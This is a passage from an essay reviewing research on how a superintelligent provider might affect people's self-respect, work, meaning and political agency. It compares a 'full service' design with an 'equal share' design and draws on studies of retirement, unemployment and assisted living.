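Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose judging AI by its effects on physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They would combine people's own reports with records and observed behaviour, and would not let gains in one area conceal serious losses in another. These rules are sensible, but nobody has yet tested the framework in a trial. Equal standing is not one of the six areas, so a provider could do well on all of them while leaving people no say.

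Renger's four statements about equal rights would help, but they might also miss the problem. People living under a superintelligence could agree that they have equal rights in everyday life because they have the same rights as their neighbours. Hostel residents could say the same even if the staff set everyone's bedtime. Researchers would also need to ask what happens when someone rejects one of the provider's decisions, and check whether anyone ever has.

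### Two designs

The effect on recipients' self-respect would depend largely on how the system helped. In a full-service design, it predicts what each person will need and supplies it before they ask. In an equal-share design, it pays everyone the same unconditional share of what it produces and otherwise helps on request. Under this design, it also gives a hint before a full solution, follows the recipient's instructions, and leaves people some work that others need done.

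Suppose a woman's roof will leak in March unless it is repaired. Under full service, machines repair it in February while she is out, and she never learns that anything was wrong. Under the equal-share design, the system warns her in January without being asked, so that the rain doesn't get in. She can have the machines repair it, pay a neighbour who enjoys roofing, or do it herself. If she wants to do it herself, the system first tells her which side of the roof to check, and only later which tile has slipped.

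| Choice | Full service | Equal share | What the nearest evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to help | Everyone, by predicted need | Everyone, by the same share | Little stigma in either |
| When to help | Before anyone asks | On request, apart from warnings and emergencies | Unrequested help is more threatening, but some people never ask |
| How much to do | Everything | A hint, then the rest if wanted | Hints suit people who want to manage alone |
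| Who directs the help | The system | The recipient | Recipients who direct their help are more satisfied |
| What people give back | Nothing | Work that others need | Helping others can improve people's opinion of themselves |

The equal-share design does better in the table, but full service could well put the woman in a better mood, because she cannot feel incompetent about a leak she never heard of and she has less to do. Like the printer whose daughter secretly paid part of his rent, though, she might have made other plans if she had known.

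Having everything provided might also weaken abilities that people no longer use. Chan and colleagues cite research that used differences between countries' pension rules to show that early retirement significantly reduces cognitive ability. Retirement is different from having everything done for you, but a life with nothing to work out would probably exercise the mind even less. A superintelligence might be able to reverse the decline, but people would then depend on it for that as well.

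Dealing with other people might also come to seem like hard work. Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that assigned people to use more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more flattering chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social interactions and were more likely to go back to the chatbot. A system that met every wish before anyone expressed it could have a stronger effect, because friends sometimes forget, disagree or need help themselves.

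The trials of self-directed assistance support letting recipients direct their help, but they involved human assistants. A disabled woman who tells her assistant to move her left leg first probably knows her body better than he does. A superintelligence might know it better than she does, and then her right to decide would have to depend on the leg being hers rather than on her expertise. Nobody has tested whether people keep believing in that right when the helper is nearly always correct.

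Hints are also harder to justify when the provider will never leave, because the woman with the leaking roof will never need to know how to mend it. Hints would then be worthwhile only for people who enjoy learning or want to be able to manage without the system, and everyone else should get the full solution as soon as they ask.

Some people will want help resisting their own requests. Rousse discusses Brian Christian's argument that good carers often act against a person's immediate wishes for the sake of her wider good. Giving a superintelligence permission to do this would be dangerous, because it could then overrule anyone. Under full service, the system might draft a woman's apology to her brother before she had realised that she was sorry. The equal-share design can let people set their own limits. If she wanted to write her own letters, she could ask the system to refuse to draft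 them for a month, and decide beforehand how she could cancel the request.

An equal share would not be enough for people who need constant care, so the system would have to add help according to need. It would need a great deal of information about them to do that, and they should be able to see that information.

### Work that others need

People who lose a job lose more than money. In 1982 the social psychologist Marie Jahoda proposed that work also provides a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Chan and colleagues report that when Creed and Macintyre tested this among unemployed Australians, financial strain was the best predictor of well-being, but status, structure and shared purpose also mattered. An equal share would remove the financial strain, and a hobby can structure a day. Status and shared purpose are harder to get if nobody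 else wants what one does.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, warn that a basic income could leave a "meaning vacuum". They propose using the gains from AI to pay for jobs that society needs and people enjoy, such as mental health support and restoring the environment. They compared 417 occupations and found that, on 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying. On 2023 estimates, this pattern had weakened or reversed. If machines take over jobs that people like, a society that wants to keep some of those jobs for people will have to do so deliberately.

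Their proposal fits a world in which machines still cannot do everything. A superintelligence could do all of these jobs better, so the work would have to be something people want from another person. Suppose 100 people in a town would each like 20 hours of human company a week, or 2,000 hours in all. If the town has 1,000 other adults, each could give two hours a week. Older people seem to need about that much volunteering to benefit from it, and Chan and colleagues add that the benefits are greater when volunteers feel appreciated.

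The system should not reserve work for people if their mistakes would seriously hurt someone else. If it could save a sick child, handing the operation to human surgeons so that they feel needed would risk the child's life.

Neither design gives people a way to leave. Even an unconditional share depends on the system continuing to provide it. People would be safer if they kept their own tools, land and food stores, could get supplies from several independent systems, and could change the rules by voting. Research on helping cannot show whether they could enforce those rules against something far more capable than themselves.

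### Would people born into such a world adapt?

People might feel useless at first, but their grandchildren would never have expected to support themselves. Unemployment already hurts less when a person's partner or other adults in the household are also out of work. Chan and colleagues describe a study of retirement in which the well-being of about 70 per cent of people changed little, while 25 per cent became less happy and then recovered, and 5 per cent improved. The study found no group whose well-being declined permanently, though it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring. Bostrom thinks that people could develop a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy art, games, nature and conversation. Hammerton found Bostrom's case persuasive and his historical examples of such cultures interesting.

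This is a good reason to expect that people would not be ashamed of having no job. But retirement is a weaker guide to people born into such a world than it seems, because many societies see retirement as something people have earned, as Chan and colleagues note, and someone who has received everything since birth has not earned it in that way. The first generation would probably find having no job harder. In a recent American poll, 67 per cent of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, and anyone who lost a job while others kept theirs would still live among people who thought so.

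People could also lose their self-respect without noticing, by adapting as well as Hill's deferential wife has. But a girl who grows up with a superintelligence can accept that it is better than she is at medicine and still think that it has no right to choose her friends. To preserve that belief, schools could teach children how to refuse the system's help and challenge its decisions, using real cases that the children sometimes win. No study has followed children who grew up with such a provider, so we don't know how well this would work.

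### Is work that machines could do better only make-believe?

Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes a common reply to worries about AI and work, which is that people can find what they get from work elsewhere, often in better activities. But a critic may say that people would only be pretending to be useful if a superintelligence could do every activity better. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, similarly question whether artificially preserved meaning can satisfy people.

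Some proposals for giving people something to do look like pretence. In one of Bostrom's ideas, which Astral Codex Ten calls "a little gimmicky", one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The sadness is real, but its only purpose is to give the climber a reason to climb. Climbing for its own sake looks less like pretence, since climbers can already hire a helicopter and choose not to, but it isn't useful to anyone else.

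The review also considers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the system would not rescue anyone, so that the risks would be real. It is unclear what should happen if a climber there falls into a crevasse and begs for help. Holding him to his promise to go without rescue would be cruel, but if the system would always save him, the risk would not be real. A zone without rescue is an extreme way to feel useful, and most people need something much more ordinary.

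Many needs can be met only by a particular person. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions Bostrom's idea of a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you, personally, to do something. The friend does not have to invent the need to make you feel useful. A widow may want her old friend to speak at the funeral, even though a machine could write a better speech. A boy wants his own father to watch him swim, and a machine that watched more attentively would not give him what he wants. Such needs depend on people continuing to want each other's company, and having everything provided might weaken that desire.

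It also matters whether people know what the system could do. If it secretly corrects everyone's work at night, the workers are in the same position as care-home residents folding napkins that staff later refold. If a town knows that machines could cook its festival dinner and chooses to cook it together, nobody is deceived. Work created to keep people occupied can be useful too. The Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men in the American countryside during the Great Depression, and Chan and colleagues cite research finding that it added about a year to their lives. Those men were poor and needed the wages, so the same gain is unlikely for people who already have everything.

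People cannot hand over the work of governing themselves without losing what makes it valuable. Bostrom barely considers politics as a source of meaning, but Astral Codex Ten suggests it because even a very rich society would have to settle questions such as whether to allow zones where no one is rescued. A superintelligence might give better answers. But when residents vote on where to build a bridge, their choice counts, and voting is real work, only if the system then builds the bridge where they chose, even if it would have picked a better place.
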